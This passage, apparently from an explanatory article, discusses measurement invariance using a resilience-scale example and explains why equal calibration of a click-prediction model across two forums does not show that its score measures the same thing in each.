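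Sočan illustrates the problem with a ten-question resilience scale that Slovenian adults completed. The scale passed the scalar test for people with more and less education. Average resilience was 0.34 standard deviations higher among people with more education, and the scale's reliability (omega) was 0.79 for them and 0.84 for the others. These differences hardly mattered for most scores. But among people who scored 12 or less out of 40, those with more education had an expected resilience at least about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those with less education and the same score. Sočan tentatively treats differences below 0.2 standard deviations as negligible.

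A platform could correct for such differences by using group averages, as Kelley's formula does. The estimates would be more accurate on average, but two members who had behaved identically would get different scores if they belonged to different groups. Whether that is acceptable can't be decided statistically, since it depends on how the platform uses the scores.

### What equal calibration tells a platform

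Platforms often check a model's calibration, or how closely its predicted probabilities match what happens. If the model gives each post in a set a 20 percent chance of a click, about 20 percent of them should get one. If the model passes this check in both the Eastfield and Millbrook forums, the platform can trust its predicted click rates about equally in both, as long as the feeds and the members' habits stay much the same. That may be all the platform needs to predict clicks.

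Good calibration in both forums doesn't show that the model measures the same value in each. The model may be well calibrated because it uses group membership or something closely related to it, such as location. In the earlier example, a model could predict half the score in Millbrook and half the score plus 0.5 in Eastfield. It would be right in both, and the underlying score would be invariant. But a model that ignored the group could also be right in both because the score was biased by just the right amount, so good calibration doesn't show whether the score is invariant.

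The clicks or replies that the model predicts may share the bias. If Eastfield's "Thanks!" button raises replies in March, it will also raise them in April. A model that predicts more replies to civil posts in Eastfield will be correct, even if members of both forums care equally about civility.

Poor calibration in one forum is just as hard to interpret. The score may work differently there, but an invariant score with ordinary measurement error would also be poorly calibrated there if the forums differed in their average concern for civility and the model ignored that difference. To tell these cases apart, the platform would need an outcome that depends on concern for civility in the same way in both forums, and evidence that the outcome itself is comparable.
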